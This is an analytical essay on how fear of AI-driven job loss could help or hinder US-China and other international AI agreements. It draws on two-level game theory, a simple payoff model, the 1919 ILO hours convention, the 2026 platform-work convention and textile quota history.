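# Fear of job loss and international agreements on AI: does it help or hinder them?

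## How fear of job loss can affect an international agreement

Governments in the United States, China and elsewhere fear that artificial intelligence (AI) will displace workers on a large scale and that unrest will follow. Workers are displaced when they lose their jobs because of imports or new technology, whether or not they find others. Some of these governments are discussing international agreements on AI, and their fear could help or hinder those discussions.

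Fear of job loss could bring rivals together, because two governments that both worry about mass unemployment have something to bargain about besides who leads in the technology. In *Sustaining human workforces in the AI era*, an opinion piece for the Chinese state newspaper *China Daily*, Pirie and Tang (2026) called the effect of automation on labour markets a more crucial question than which country wins the AI race. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* cites mass unemployment and social unrest among its reasons for a treaty. Chinese policy insiders ranked jobs sixth among seven AI risks in 2024 and far higher in 2026, according to Sheehan in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*.

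Fear of job loss could also drive governments apart. A government may decide that its workers will suffer most if foreign firms adopt AI first, and respond by racing, which means speeding up AI development or use so that a rival doesn't get ahead. It may also turn to protectionism, shielding domestic firms or workers from foreign competition with tariffs, quotas, bans or subsidies. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quotes one argument against an American pause: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Tawil reported in *The AI Labor Debate* (2026) that some American policymakers see faster adoption as a national security imperative. It would also bring any displacement of workers sooner.

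### Three kinds of agreement

The effect of fear of job loss depends largely on what the agreement would do. An opening agreement removes barriers, for example by cutting tariffs, so it may cause job losses. A restraint agreement limits or slows something, such as textile exports or the use of AI. A safety agreement covers testing, incident warnings or human control, and does not itself limit how widely AI is used.

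Most experience with how job loss affects diplomacy comes from trade, mainly from agreements that open markets. A worker whose factory will close if a tariff falls is likely to oppose the cut, but the same worker might support a treaty that slows AI if AI threatened the job instead. So a lesson from trade, such as that workers' fear of job loss makes agreements harder to reach, may be reversed for AI.

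Fear of job loss might lead workers to support an international agreement that restrains AI rather than oppose it, but this is not certain. Workers might prefer money and retraining to a treaty. Firms and customers who gain from AI would oppose restraint, much as exporters support open trade. And workers who blame a rival country for their lost jobs may distrust any agreement with that country.

Fear of job loss affects safety agreements less. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes talks about narrowly defined dangers, such as models that help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and exchanges on testing protocols and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). These measures would not save or eliminate many jobs. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects both countries to gain from sharing advances in testing and safeguards, whichever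 country makes them. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, argue that the two countries are not ready to slow down but still have plenty to talk about, which implies that a safety agreement is within reach but a restraint agreement is not.

Safety measures and restraint can be hard to separate. The Center for American Progress wants an emergency line for urgent safety concerns. It also wants the two governments to define what threat would be serious enough to make them slow the most advanced AI, which is a first step toward restraint.

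### Two-level games and the win-set

The political scientist Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) gives the standard account of how domestic pressure affects international negotiations. In this account, a national leader negotiates with foreign counterparts and, at the same time, with legislators, ministries, unions and business groups at home. The negotiators first reach a tentative deal, and then the people at home ratify or reject it. Putnam calls all the international deals that a government could get accepted at home its "win-set". Two governments can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

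Suppose two governments are negotiating a cut in a 40 percent tariff on shoes. The exporting country must make concessions in return, and its legislature will accept no cut smaller than 10 percentage points. The importing country's legislature will accept a cut of up to 25 points, so any cut between 10 and 25 can pass in both. Then shoe workers in the importing country begin to fear for their jobs, and their legislature lowers its limit to 15. A deal is still possible, and on better terms for the importer, because its negotiators can truthfully say that their legislature would reject a larger cut. If the limit drops to 5, no cut can pass in both legislatures.

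Putnam's general rule is that the less people stand to lose from having no agreement, the fewer agreements they will accept. The shoe workers keep their jobs if there is no tariff cut, so they lose nothing by refusing one, and their alarm shrinks the win-set. In a negotiation over limits on AI, workers who fear displacement do stand to lose from having no agreement, because the displacement would then go ahead. The rule therefore predicts that their fear enlarges the win-set, provided that they have political weight and believe the limits would work.

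Division within a country can also help it reach an international agreement. Putnam imagined voters considering two possible deals, A and B. If 45 percent would accept only A, 45 percent would accept only B and the last 10 percent would accept either, each deal would pass with 55 percent. If 90 percent would accept only A, B would fail. A country split between workers who fear AI and firms that want it might therefore give its negotiators more room to make a deal than a country united in wanting to win.

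His main historical case, the Bonn summit of 1978, supports this. West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus, Japan promised to pursue faster growth, and the United States promised to lift controls on domestic oil prices. Each government had a faction that already wanted the measure foreigners were demanding, and foreign pressure helped that faction prevail. Officials who want to slow AI to protect jobs could use a rival's demands in the same way.

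Ratification doesn't require a vote or a democracy. Putnam mentions the Japanese military's part in ratifying the London Naval Treaty of 1930. Chinese leaders also need the support of ministries and other powerful groups. But an entrenched dictatorship has more trouble than a democracy in convincing foreigners that domestic opinion rules out a concession, so domestic opinion gives it less bargaining leverage.

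A leader may also sign an agreement in good faith but be unable to deliver because ratification fails. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, and it is more likely when win-sets are small. The theory is useful for knowing what to look for but weak for forecasting, because nobody can observe a win-set directly. Even the negotiators at Bonn usually misjudged each other's domestic politics.

### Open trade with protection at home

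After the Second World War, governments had to make open trade acceptable to people who had lived through the Depression. In *International Regimes, Transactions, and Change* (1982), the political scientist John Ruggie called their solution "embedded liberalism".

He compared the post-war compromise with two earlier arrangements. Under the gold standard before 1914, central banks prioritized keeping the currency's value fixed, and incomes and credit at home had to adjust. Between the wars, governments increasingly refused to impose that adjustment on their citizens. They tried to protect prices and employment with exchange controls and import quotas, and the international monetary order broke into separate blocs. The post-war compromise kept trade multilateral, with common rules for many countries, and left each government free to intervene at home to stabilize its economy.

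The text of the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade shows this compromise. It called for substantial tariff reductions but did not require them. A country could take emergency action if imports resulting from an earlier tariff concession threatened to injure a domestic producer. It could also restrict import quantities to protect its balance of payments, even if its own full-employment policy had caused the problem. Ruggie argued that these exceptions were part of the bargain, although many saw the system as free trade with a lot of cheating.

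Protecting workers at home reduced what they could lose from agreements to open trade. This enlarged what Putnam calls the "win-set", the range of agreements that could win domestic approval. The history is consistent with this explanation but cannot prove it, because the United States, then enormously powerful, was also pressing hard for open trade. Ruggie argued that a dominant power could not have rescued the interwar system without a similar compromise between open trade and protection for workers, but he conceded that such counterfactual history is "little better than a parlor game".

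The bargain has since come under strain. In a later essay, Ruggie described a fear that if it broke down, the public would stop supporting the open economy. Mansfield and Rudra (2021), in *Embedded Liberalism in the Digital Era*, argue that researchers have paid too little attention to technology as a cause of this strain. Digital tools let firms combine rich countries' technology with poorer countries' cheap labour, which hurt low-skilled workers in the industrial countries. Imports and technology were displacing people together, so it is hard for a worker or a voter to know which to blame.

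### A game between two countries

Each side may want an agreement to restrain AI and still want to break it. Neither Putnam's two-level model nor Ruggie's bargain captures this difficulty well, but a simple game can show when it arises.

Two governments each choose either to deploy AI fast or to restrain it. Fast deployment brings growth worth *b* and unrest that does harm *u*. A country that deploys while its rival restrains also takes market share worth *s* from the rival. Each country gets 0 if both restrain and *b* − *u* if both deploy. If only one deploys, it gets *b* + *s* − *u* and the other gets −*s*. This example uses invented values of 4 for *b* and 3 for *s*, and only their order matters much. Each row below gives one country's result at a different level of harm from unrest.

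| Unrest cost *u* | Both restrain | Both deploy | It alone deploys | It alone restrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| 5 | 0 | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| 8 | 0 | −4 | −1 | −3 |

When *u* is below 4, growth outweighs unrest. Both governments then prefer mutual deployment to mutual restraint, so they would not agree to restraint even if they fear unrest.

When *u* is between 4 and 7, the two sides share an interest in restraint but cannot easily act on it. At *u* = 5, both would rather restrain together (0) than deploy together (−1). But each does better by 2 if it deploys, whatever the other does. It gets 2 instead of 0 if its rival restrains, and −1 instead of −3 if its rival deploys. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both sides deploy.

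When *u* is above 7, each government restrains deployment without a treaty. At *u* = 8, for example, deploying makes a country worse off by 1 whatever its rival does, so a treaty would only formalize what both governments would do anyway.

The two cut-offs are *b* and *b* + *s*. Market share doesn't affect the lower cut-off, because one country's gain is the other's loss, but it sets the width of the middle range. If *s* were 6, countries would be tempted to break an agreement until *u* reached 10. The hope that fear creates a common interest is a claim about *u*, and the warning that it makes countries race each other is largely a claim about *s*, so both can be right.

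Several recent works describe situations in or near the middle range. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sketches a future in which countries agree to slow automation and any country that cheats captures the others' markets. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), mainly a model of excessive automation among competing firms, says that a tax on automation in one country could push adoption offshore. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that accelerating is plausibly the better choice whether rivals restrain or accelerate. In the game, this is true only while *u* is below 7, so it would no longer hold if unrest at home were high enough.

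Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident that the other is also constrained. In the middle range of this game, that confidence is not enough to sustain an agreement, because a government certain of its rival's restraint still gains 2 by deploying. It would also have to expect a penalty greater than 2. Wagman's proposal does include enforceable brakes, which matter more in this game than confidence does.

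Writers on the race to build very powerful AI have used similar games. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents the view of those who favour racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and the other gets 0. The paper rejects this model because it understates the dangers of racing, may overstate the benefits of winning, and ignores how one country's choice influences the other's. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that pausing work on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest if that state judges the harm from losing control to be great enough. In that paper's model, however, a catastrophe ruins both countries, whoever caused it. Unrest from job loss affects the country that deploys the AI, so layoffs in a rival country do not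 by themselves give a state a reason to seek a treaty.

Countries will also differ in how much unrest they expect. Let *u* be 3 in country X and 6 in country Y. If both deploy, X gets 1 and Y gets −2. Mutual restraint would give each 0, so Y would gain 2 and X would lose 1. X will refuse unless Y pays it something between 1 and 2. A payment of 1.5 would leave each country half a point better off than if both deployed. If *u* were 4.5 in Y, Y would gain only 0.5 from restraint, too little to compensate X.

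A payment makes the deal worth signing, but X could still break it and get 4 by deploying alone, even if the payments stopped. The payment also needs ratification. Putnam points out that a concession's effect on ratification depends on how many wavering supporters it wins over, not on its total value to the country that receives it. If Y pays by cutting a tariff, it attaches an opening agreement to a restraint agreement and gives some of its own workers a new reason to object.

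### What the game leaves out

The game treats each country as a single player, although the growth may benefit shareholders while the unrest may start among clerks. How a government weighs growth against unrest depends on the domestic politics that Putnam describes.

It also treats the unrest cost as fixed. Governments can lower that cost through adjustment assistance, such as income support and retraining for workers displaced by a particular cause. Suppose this help lowers *u* from 5 to 3 in both countries, even after counting its expense. Neither government would then want the mutual restraint that was worth having before. Protection at home, which made opening agreements acceptable in Ruggie's account, could thus remove the demand for a restraint agreement on AI. Workers might be no worse off without the agreement, if the help is real.

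In the game, a country that restrains alone has no unrest, but in practice cheap services from an AI-using rival could still displace its workers. If this lowered the payoff from restraining alone by 2, to −5, then for *u* between 7 and 9 each government would restrain if it expected the other to, and deploy otherwise. Roussel and colleagues find a similar zone in their model and call it Trust. In that zone, Wagman's confidence would be enough for both governments to restrain.

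When governments deal with each other repeatedly, more fear makes an agreement easier to keep, within the middle range. Suppose again that *u* = 5, and that an agreement, once broken, never revives. The country that breaks it gains 2 in the first year and loses 1 in every year after. A government then gains nothing overall by cheating if it values each year at least two-thirds as much as the year before. At *u* = 6, one-third is enough.

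Nobody knows *u*, though. Tawil sorts forecasters into three groups. The alarmed expect AI to replace much white-collar labour within about a decade, the patient expect displacement over several decades, and the excited expect more new work than lost work. Governments that believed different groups would disagree about whether there was anything to negotiate.

Finally, the players in the game can see each other's moves. A tariff is public, but a foreign inspector would have trouble telling whether a bank had stopped hiring clerks because of AI or because business was slow.

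## The eight-hour-day convention of 1919

The governments that made peace after the First World War feared strikes and revolution at home, and in 1919 their delegates adopted an international limit on working hours. They feared unrest in general more than job displacement. The case is still relevant to AI because the limit was an agreement among industrial competitors to restrain themselves. Any country that kept to it alone risked losing trade to countries that didn't.

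### Why governments founded the ILO

The Treaty of Versailles, signed on 28 June 1919, created the International Labour Organization (ILO), which brings together delegates of governments, employers and workers to set labour standards. According to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, the ILO's founders wanted to align countries' social laws. They hoped to meet trade union demands and to contain Bolshevism, the movement that had seized power in Russia in 1917.

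The ILO's founders also argued, in the preamble to its constitution, that any nation that fails to adopt humane conditions of labour stands in the way of others that want to improve theirs. If a cotton mill cuts its working day from ten hours to eight and keeps daily pay the same, each hour of labour costs a quarter more. Unless its workers produce more per hour, foreign mills that still run ten-hour days can undersell it. A legislature may therefore refuse to pass an eight-hour law alone, even if it would pass one alongside rival countries. European states hoped that international labour laws would limit this kind of economic warfare, according to E-International Relations, a website on world politics.

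The ILO's first conference opened in Washington on 29 October 1919, with working hours first on its agenda. A month later it adopted the *Hours of Work (Industry) Convention, 1919*, which limited work in mines, factories, construction and transport to eight hours a day and 48 hours a week. Managers and family businesses were exempt, and plants that had to run continuously could average 56 hours a week. Employers had to pay at least a quarter extra for the overtime that national regulations allowed.

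Several countries got easier terms. Japan could keep a 57-hour week, or 60 hours in raw silk, although its underground miners and workers under 15 came under the 48-hour limit. India had to adopt only a 60-hour week. Greece and Romania got more time to comply; Greek spinning mills, for example, had until July 1924. The convention did not apply to China, Persia or Siam, whose working hours the delegates left to a future meeting. These terms made the text acceptable to more governments but weakened its protection against competition from countries with longer hours, because a British mill on 48 hours would still compete with Japanese mills on 57 and Indian mills on 60.

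### Who ratified, and on what conditions

Voting for an ILO convention does not bind a country to it. The hours convention needed only two ratifications to enter into force. It did so on 13 June 1921 and then bound only the countries that had ratified it. The table shows where ten large or industrial countries stood on three dates. It is based on lists that British ministers gave Parliament, recorded in the official reports of debates, Hansard (1924), Hansard (1930) and Hansard (1938).

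| Country | June 1924 | November 1930 | March 1938 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | No | No | No |
| Germany | No | No | No |
| Japan | No | No | No |
| United States | Not an ILO member | Not an ILO member | No |
| France | No | Conditional | Conditional |
| Italy | No | Conditional | Conditional |
| Belgium | No | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | No | No | Yes |
| Czechoslovakia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| India | Yes | Yes | Yes |

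Five countries had ratified the convention by June 1924: Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, and three that had special terms in the text, India, Greece and Romania. India ratified on 14 July 1921 and remains bound today, according to the V.V. Giri National Labour Institute's *Ratification for India*. By November 1930 nine countries had ratified in full and five conditionally. By March 1938, 18 had ratified in full and four conditionally, but seven of the nine countries that had joined the full list since 1930 were in the Americas, and Canada was the only major industrial economy among those seven.

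Several governments openly gave competition as their reason for waiting. According to a written answer by Britain's minister of labour in Hansard (1924), the Dutch legislature approved ratification, but the Crown held it back until enough of the Netherlands' industrial competitors were certain to ratify. Belgium wanted the great powers that competed with it to ratify first. Finland pointed out that Sweden had not ratified.

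Other countries had reasons unrelated to competition. Switzerland already had eight-hour laws, which its voters had accepted in a 1920 referendum, and its government thought it could not fit them to the convention. Cuba would have had to exclude raw sugar, its main industry. Canada's federal government regarded working hours as a matter for the provinces.

France, Italy, Austria and Latvia ratified on condition that the convention would bind them only once certain competitors had ratified too. France named Germany and Britain. Italy named Germany, Britain, Belgium, France and Switzerland. Austria required ratification by the main industrial states of Europe and by the neighbours it traded with. Latvia required ratification by any three of the world's chief industrial states.

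These conditions protected each country from being undersold, but they also made each ratification depend on others. If Britain and Germany had ratified, France would have been bound. Italy would still have been waiting for Switzerland, which had no plans to ratify, and Austria would probably have been waiting for both of them. By 1938 Britain and Germany could no longer both ratify, because Germany had left the ILO.

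France was already applying the eight-hour day when its Chamber of Deputies voted unanimously to ratify the convention if Germany did. According to a document of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, the French also set this condition to give German unions a strong argument to use against their employers and their government. The French meant foreign pressure to work as it later did at the Bonn summit, but Germany never ratified.

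Britain's refusal to ratify did the most damage, because France and Italy had made their own ratification conditional on Britain's. In Britain, collective agreements set many workers' hours, and governments objected that the convention's fixed limits conflicted with those agreements, notably on the railways. A Labour government proposed legislation in 1924 but lost office that year.

The United States hosted the Washington conference, but the Senate did not ratify the Treaty of Versailles, and the country did not join the ILO until 1934. Until then, the organization could not bind one of the greatest industrial competitors of its European members.

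### Did competition empty the convention?

On one reading, shared fear produced a lasting institution. The ILO was part of the League of Nations but outlived it, and has kept adopting conventions for more than a century. It spent part of the 1940s in exile in Montreal. The Daily Star's *UN labour body, survivor from League of Nations, turns 100* reported that French, German and Russian leaders were due to attend its centenary conference in 2019.

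A less favourable reading is that fear produced the convention, but competition then left it with little effect. The ratification record largely supports this reading for the convention itself. Nineteen years after the Washington conference, it did not bind Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan or the United States.

The eight-hour day spread much further than the convention. Between the Armistice and June 1924, more than 20 countries passed eight-hour laws of varying scope, but only five ratified the convention. France, Belgium, Japan, Italy and Poland all limited working hours by law or decree without ratifying, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1924). Governments resisted the international commitment. A parliament could loosen its own law whenever trade turned bad, but a country that ratified could not give notice to leave until June 1931, and notice took another year to take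 effect. Germany used that freedom in December 1923, when it relaxed its eight-hour rules.

Competition doesn't explain every country's decision, though. Belgium had ratified unconditionally by February 1927 (Hansard, 1927), although neither Britain nor Germany had. Spain moved from conditional to full ratification between 1930 and 1938.

Britain and Germany could also have made their ratification conditional, as France did. In the two-country game, a government that wants mutual restraint loses nothing by ratifying conditionally, because the limit never applies to it alone. Neither did, which suggests that they objected to the terms, highly valued their freedom to change course, or doubted that their rivals would comply.

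Ratifications of the other 1919 conventions also count against a simple explanation. By 1948 the hours convention had 25 ratifications, according to the National Library of New Zealand's *List of Conventions Giving Number of Ratifications of Each Convention*. The unemployment convention, which mainly concerned statistics and public employment offices and so cost employers little, had 32. The ban on night work for women also had 32, although it did restrict employers, and the maternity protection convention had only 17. These counts are weak evidence either way because they give a small state the same weight as a large one, but they suggest that the hours convention's failure was not unusual.

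It is harder to say whether the convention shortened anyone's working day. Many of the countries that ratified it might have passed the same laws anyway, and many that did not ratify it passed them too. Its clearest possible benefit was to stop governments from weakening or repealing those laws, but the governments most tempted to do so had the strongest reason not to bind themselves by ratifying.

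### Fear, unions and wartime promises

Governments' fear of revolution may have contributed less to the ILO's creation than the speed of events in 1919 suggests. According to the reference publisher Salem Press, trade unionists meeting in Britain in 1916 drew up a detailed list of labour rights for the peace treaty and plans for an international labour office. Unions from the Central Powers, the alliance led by Germany and Austria-Hungary, prepared counter-proposals in 1917. The 1916 programme came before the Bolshevik Revolution, so fear of Bolshevism cannot explain its contents.

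The historian Reiner Tosstorff considers the international labour movement the true initiator of the ILO. His *The International Trade-Union Movement and the Founding of the International Labour Organization* (2005) describes the unions' programme as compensation they expected for supporting the war. Politicians took it up in 1919 to give society some stability.

The idea also did not come only from unions. Before the war, an association mostly of reformers and officials had been preparing international labour conventions with little union involvement, and the outbreak of fighting prevented discussion of its latest drafts. Governments were therefore working on such agreements before they owed labour for its part in the war and before the Russian Revolution.

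It is plausible that reformers and unions supplied the convention's content, the war gave unions a claim on their governments, and fear of revolution persuaded governments to honour that claim quickly. These causes are hard to separate. After 1917, union pressure alarmed ministers more because they could see what might follow if they ignored it, and breaking a promise to workers was more dangerous.

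Timing may also explain why adoption was much easier than ratification. Delegates adopted the convention within five months of the peace treaty, but most decisions on ratification came years later, when revolution in western Europe looked less likely and governments were again comparing their costs with their neighbours'. In Putnam's terms, fear of revolution may have enlarged the win-set while delegates were writing the text, then faded before legislatures had to decide whether to accept it.

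### Platform work and management by algorithm

The ILO's most recent major convention concerns platform work, in which people get jobs such as deliveries, taxi rides or online data labelling through an app or website. The software often sets their pay, allocates their tasks and suspends their accounts. In June 2025 delegates voted 1,480 to 1,064 to prepare a binding convention, along with a non-binding recommendation with more detailed guidance, according to *Is This a Giant Leap in the Making?* (2025) by CICOPA, an organization of cooperatives. The totals are large because the ILO weights committee votes to give governments, employers and workers equal strength. Employers argued that the ILO should guide national laws rather than write them. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Commits to International Standards on Gig Work* (2025) reports that the United States, India and Switzerland were among the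 governments opposed.

On 12 June 2026 the conference adopted the convention, its 193rd, by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. China voted in favour and the United States against, while Britain and India abstained, according to Dawn's *UN labour organisation adopts first treaty to protect gig workers* (2026). The American delegate argued that prescriptive, binding rules in a fast-changing part of the economy would hinder innovation and harm the workers they were meant to help.

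The lopsided vote owed much to a deal between employers and unions. The European Union supported the convention but complained in its closing statement, *ILC114* (2026), that the two groups had presented governments with a *fait accompli*. Delegates ran out of time to finish the recommendation. They asked the ILO's Governing Body to take it up in November, according to ITUC-Asia Pacific (2026), a regional trade union body.

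The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) requires governments that ratify it to make platforms tell workers how automated systems monitor and evaluate them and make decisions about their work. Workers can ask for a written explanation of a significant decision that harms them. If a platform withholds pay or closes an account, they can also ask for a review with appropriate human involvement. Like the 1919 convention, this one allows exceptions. A government may exclude limited categories of platforms or workers after consulting representatives of employers and workers.

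The convention regulates how software manages workers but does not address whether software may replace them. A taxi platform could comply fully and still replace its drivers with self-driving cars. The vote is therefore weak evidence of whether governments would accept limits on replacing workers with AI.

China's vote for the convention is also weak evidence of what China would do if bound, since only ratification would create an obligation. The convention protects freedom of association, but Chinese workers may not form independent unions and can go to prison for organizing, as Human Rights Watch's *Gig Workers in China Need More Than Promises* (2026) points out. It cites a government-affiliated think tank's estimate that some 320 million people in China rely on flexible, task-based work. In April 2026 the Chinese government issued a document that promised these workers better pay, rest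 and social security but also called for tighter Communist Party control over them.

Fear of foreign competition may hold back ratification less than it did in the 1920s. A delivery rider in Paris doesn't compete with one in Shanghai, so France could raise riders' pay without losing their work to China. But the convention also covers data labelling and content moderation, which platforms can move to wherever labour is cheapest. A government that hosts such work may prefer to wait until its competitors have ratified.

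## Textile quotas, 1961 to 2008

The hours convention of 1919 never bound most of the large industrial countries, but governments later agreed on binding textile quotas, which lasted in one form or another from 1961 to 2008. A quota caps how much of a product one country may sell to another in a year. Importing countries wanted quotas because cheap foreign cloth and clothing threatened factory jobs, and exporting countries agreed to them. These agreements are the main case in which governments have negotiated how fast workers would lose their jobs.

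### From cotton to nearly all textiles

On 2 May 1961 President John F. Kennedy announced a programme to help the American textile and clothing industry, which employed more than 2 million people according to his *Statement by the President on the Differential in Cotton Costs* (1962). The programme's text, published by the American Presidency Project, called for a conference of the main importing and exporting countries and promised careful consideration of any request from the industry for protection under existing law. According to *Cotton Textiles*, a Hong Kong government paper, the United States called the talks under pressure from its industry and to head off action by Congress.

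The countries met in Geneva that July and agreed to control trade in cotton textiles for 12 months. A five-year Long-Term Arrangement followed in October 1962. Kennedy also wanted lower tariffs in general and needed southern votes in Congress, and Time's *Public Policy* presented textile protection as the concession needed to win those votes. An agreement to restrict trade in one industry was thus part of Kennedy's plan to win approval for agreements that opened trade in others.

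Limits on cotton gave exporters a reason to switch to other fibres. The Long-Term Arrangement, printed in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad (1963), covered goods that were more than half cotton by weight. It let importing countries act against producers who changed fibres only to escape the limits. The Multi-Fibre Arrangement of 1974 added wool and man-made fibres, and from 1986 the limits could cover nearly all fibres, according to UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body.

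| Agreement | Products | Usual quota growth per year | Planned term | Actual end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Arrangement, 1962 | Cotton | 5% | 5 years | 1973 |
| Multi-Fibre Arrangement, 1974 | Cotton, wool, man-made fibres; later most others | 6% | 4 years | 1994 |
| Phase-out, 1995 | Products still under quota | Faster in each stage | 10 years | 2004 |
| EU–China deal, 2005 | 10 product groups | 8–12.5% | To end of 2007, with vaguer terms for 2008 | 2008 |
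| US–China deal, 2006 | 34 products | About 10–17% | 3 years | 2008 |

### How a quota worked

Under the Multi-Fibre Arrangement, formally GATT's *Arrangement Regarding International Trade in Textiles* (1973), an importing government that wanted to limit imports had to name a product and a country whose exports were disrupting its market, then ask that country for talks. The limit could not normally be lower than actual trade in a recent 12-month period ending at least two months before the request. This gap kept firms from raising their quota by rushing out shipments once they heard that talks were coming. A limit on AI based on current use would need a similar rule, or countries would gain by adopting AI quickly before the limit took effect.

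If the limit stayed in place, it normally had to rise by at least 6 percent a year. At that rate a limit doubles in about 12 years, so the arrangement slowed the growth of imports but did not stop it. Exporters could also exceed the limit for one product by about 7 percent if their total stayed within the overall limit.

The importing government had to show that imports were causing serious damage. Damage from technological change did not count, so the arrangement did not cover workers who lost their jobs to better looms at home.

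In 1995 the World Trade Organization (WTO) took over the system based on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), and its members agreed to end textile quotas within ten years. Until a quota ended, it had to grow faster, in stages of three, four and three years. Malaga and Mohanty calculate that a growth rate of 6 percent a year rose to 6.96 percent in the first stage, 8.7 percent in the second and 11.05 percent in the third. At those rates, a quota of 100,000 shirts would have reached about 234,000 after a decade, compared with 179,000 at a steady 6 percent.

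Importing countries had wide freedom to choose which products to release from quotas first. Although governments had negotiated ten years of gradual change, these countries left about 80 percent of the restricted goods until the last stage, on 1 January 2005, according to a later UNCTAD paper.

### Why exporters agreed

Exporters often had little to gain by refusing. Under the Multi-Fibre Arrangement, an importing country could impose a limit by itself if 60 days of talks failed, whereas a negotiated deal had to be more generous overall. Exporters had also faced threats before these rules existed. Time reported that the US Tariff Commission was considering a new tariff of 8.5 cents a pound on imported cotton textiles while American officials were pressing 19 countries to sign the Long-Term Arrangement. In Putnam's terms, exporters stood to lose from no agreement, so they were willing to accept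 a wider range of terms.

Quotas could also be profitable for exporters. Suppose a shirt costs $5 to make and ship, and a quota makes shirts scarce enough to sell for $6. If the exporting country's government gives out export licences for free, a firm with a licence earns an extra dollar on each shirt. Under a $1 tariff, the importing country's government would collect that dollar instead.

In the two-country game, the country that fears unrest more can pay the other to accept restraint. Quota profits were such a payment. Shoppers in the importing country funded it through higher prices, so no legislature had to vote for the money.

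Weaker exporters had a further reason to like quotas, which guaranteed them a share of rich countries' markets and held back stronger competitors. In *Safeguards on Textile and Apparel Imports from China*, a report for the US Congress, Jones (2006) describes their campaign to prolong the system. In 2004 textile associations from 47 countries backed a call to consider extending the quotas for three years. Mauritius asked for an emergency WTO meeting, then joined Bangladesh, Sri Lanka and several other countries in asking the WTO to study the costs of ending quotas. China, India and Brazil, which stood to gain from free trade in textiles, mainly caused the deadlock that followed.

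### China's entry and the surge of 2005

When China joined the WTO in December 2001, it accepted a special textile clause that ran until the end of 2008. According to the WTO's report on the terms of entry, any member could request talks if Chinese textiles were disrupting or threatening to disrupt its market. China then had to hold its shipments of the product to no more than 7.5 percent above a recent 12-month level, or 6 percent for wool. If the talks failed, the importing country could keep the limit for up to a year before it had to apply again. By contrast, ordinary American safeguards, which are temporary barriers against import surges, required an injury finding by a trade commission and a decision by the president. China accepted the risk of future limits in return for an agreement that opened trade.

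The sock trade gave an early sign of what would happen without quotas. According to an American industry petition that Jones cites, imports from China rose from under 1 million dozen pairs in 2001 to 22 million dozen in 2003. American sock makers cut their workforce from 19,300 to 16,000 over the same two years. The United States limited imports of Chinese socks in October 2004.

After the general quotas ended, the United States imported almost $17.7 billion of Chinese textiles and clothing from January to August 2005, over 50 percent more than a year earlier, according to Reuters' *US, China reach textile agreement* (2005). Imports of some products rose by more than 1,000 percent. In the European Union, imports of Chinese pullovers in the first quarter were more than six times as high as a year earlier. Some of the recorded increase may not have been new trade. Chinese executives told journalists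 that firms had previously disguised Chinese goods as exports from Hong Kong, Macau or Taiwan and were now reporting their true origin.

The EU threatened to use the textile clause, as the United States was already doing. On 10 June 2005 China agreed that ten groups of its exports to the EU would grow by no more than 8 to 12.5 percent a year, as DW's *EU, China Settle Textiles Row* (2005) reported. The European Commission (2005) said this would give European producers time to adjust. Denmark, one of two member states that did not support the deal, considered it too restrictive, according to a government note to the Danish parliament (Folketinget, 2005).

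Importers had already ordered more than the new quotas allowed. By late August, 48.3 million sweaters and 17.1 million pairs of trousers were stuck in European ports, according to French government figures in China Daily (2005). The EU and China agreed on 5 September to share the burden of the excess goods.

The United States reached a broader deal with China on 8 November, covering 34 products, while American limits under the textile clause covered 19. USTR's *Benefits from Establishing Quotas on Certain Chinese Apparel Exports* (2005), a fact sheet from the US trade negotiators, estimated that the deal let China export only 3.2 percent more of the covered goods over three years than if the United States had used the clause against all of them every year.

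China also gained certainty. The United States promised restraint in using the clause against other products, released most of the goods it had blocked in 2005, and did not count them against the new quotas. American producers no longer had to show market disruption each year. American importers still opposed quotas, but Jones reports that they found the deal more predictable than the limits it replaced. Each side had reason to prefer the agreement to a series of disputes that China would probably have lost.

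### Did the quotas save jobs?

The limits on China slowed its exports. In the first four months of 2006, the volume of American textile and clothing imports from China rose less than 5 percent from a year earlier, according to Jones.

It is much less clear that quotas saved jobs in the countries that imposed them. Limiting imports from one country leaves room for imports from another, and many firms moved production to countries that had unused quotas or no quotas. The tralac trade centre reports that many consider quotas the most important cause of the industry's spread around the world. In the last years of the quota system, from 1998 on, the volume of American textile and clothing imports from all countries rose 81 percent, while American production steadily declined. Retailers attributed many of the lost jobs to better technology rather than imports. They had an interest in that conclusion,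 but it is plausible.

The European figures for 2005 show a similar pattern. Minder (2005) reported in the *Financial Times* that the EU's textile imports from China rose 40 percent in eight months, while its total textile imports barely changed. China mostly took sales from other exporting countries in Asia and Africa. A limit on Chinese goods would therefore have protected many workers in those countries, but perhaps few in Europe.

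Quotas probably delayed some job losses, which can help workers. A mill worker who was 50 in 1974 and kept the job for 15 more years could retire from it. But delay is most useful if an industry shrinks gradually or its workers find other jobs in the meantime. Governments left most quotas in place until the last day of the phase-out, which suggests that they were mainly avoiding complaints.

The quotas raised the price of clothes for shoppers. Among poor countries, they held back the most competitive exporters and sheltered the weaker ones. Many of the weaker exporters then built industries that depended on them, which made ending the quotas more painful.

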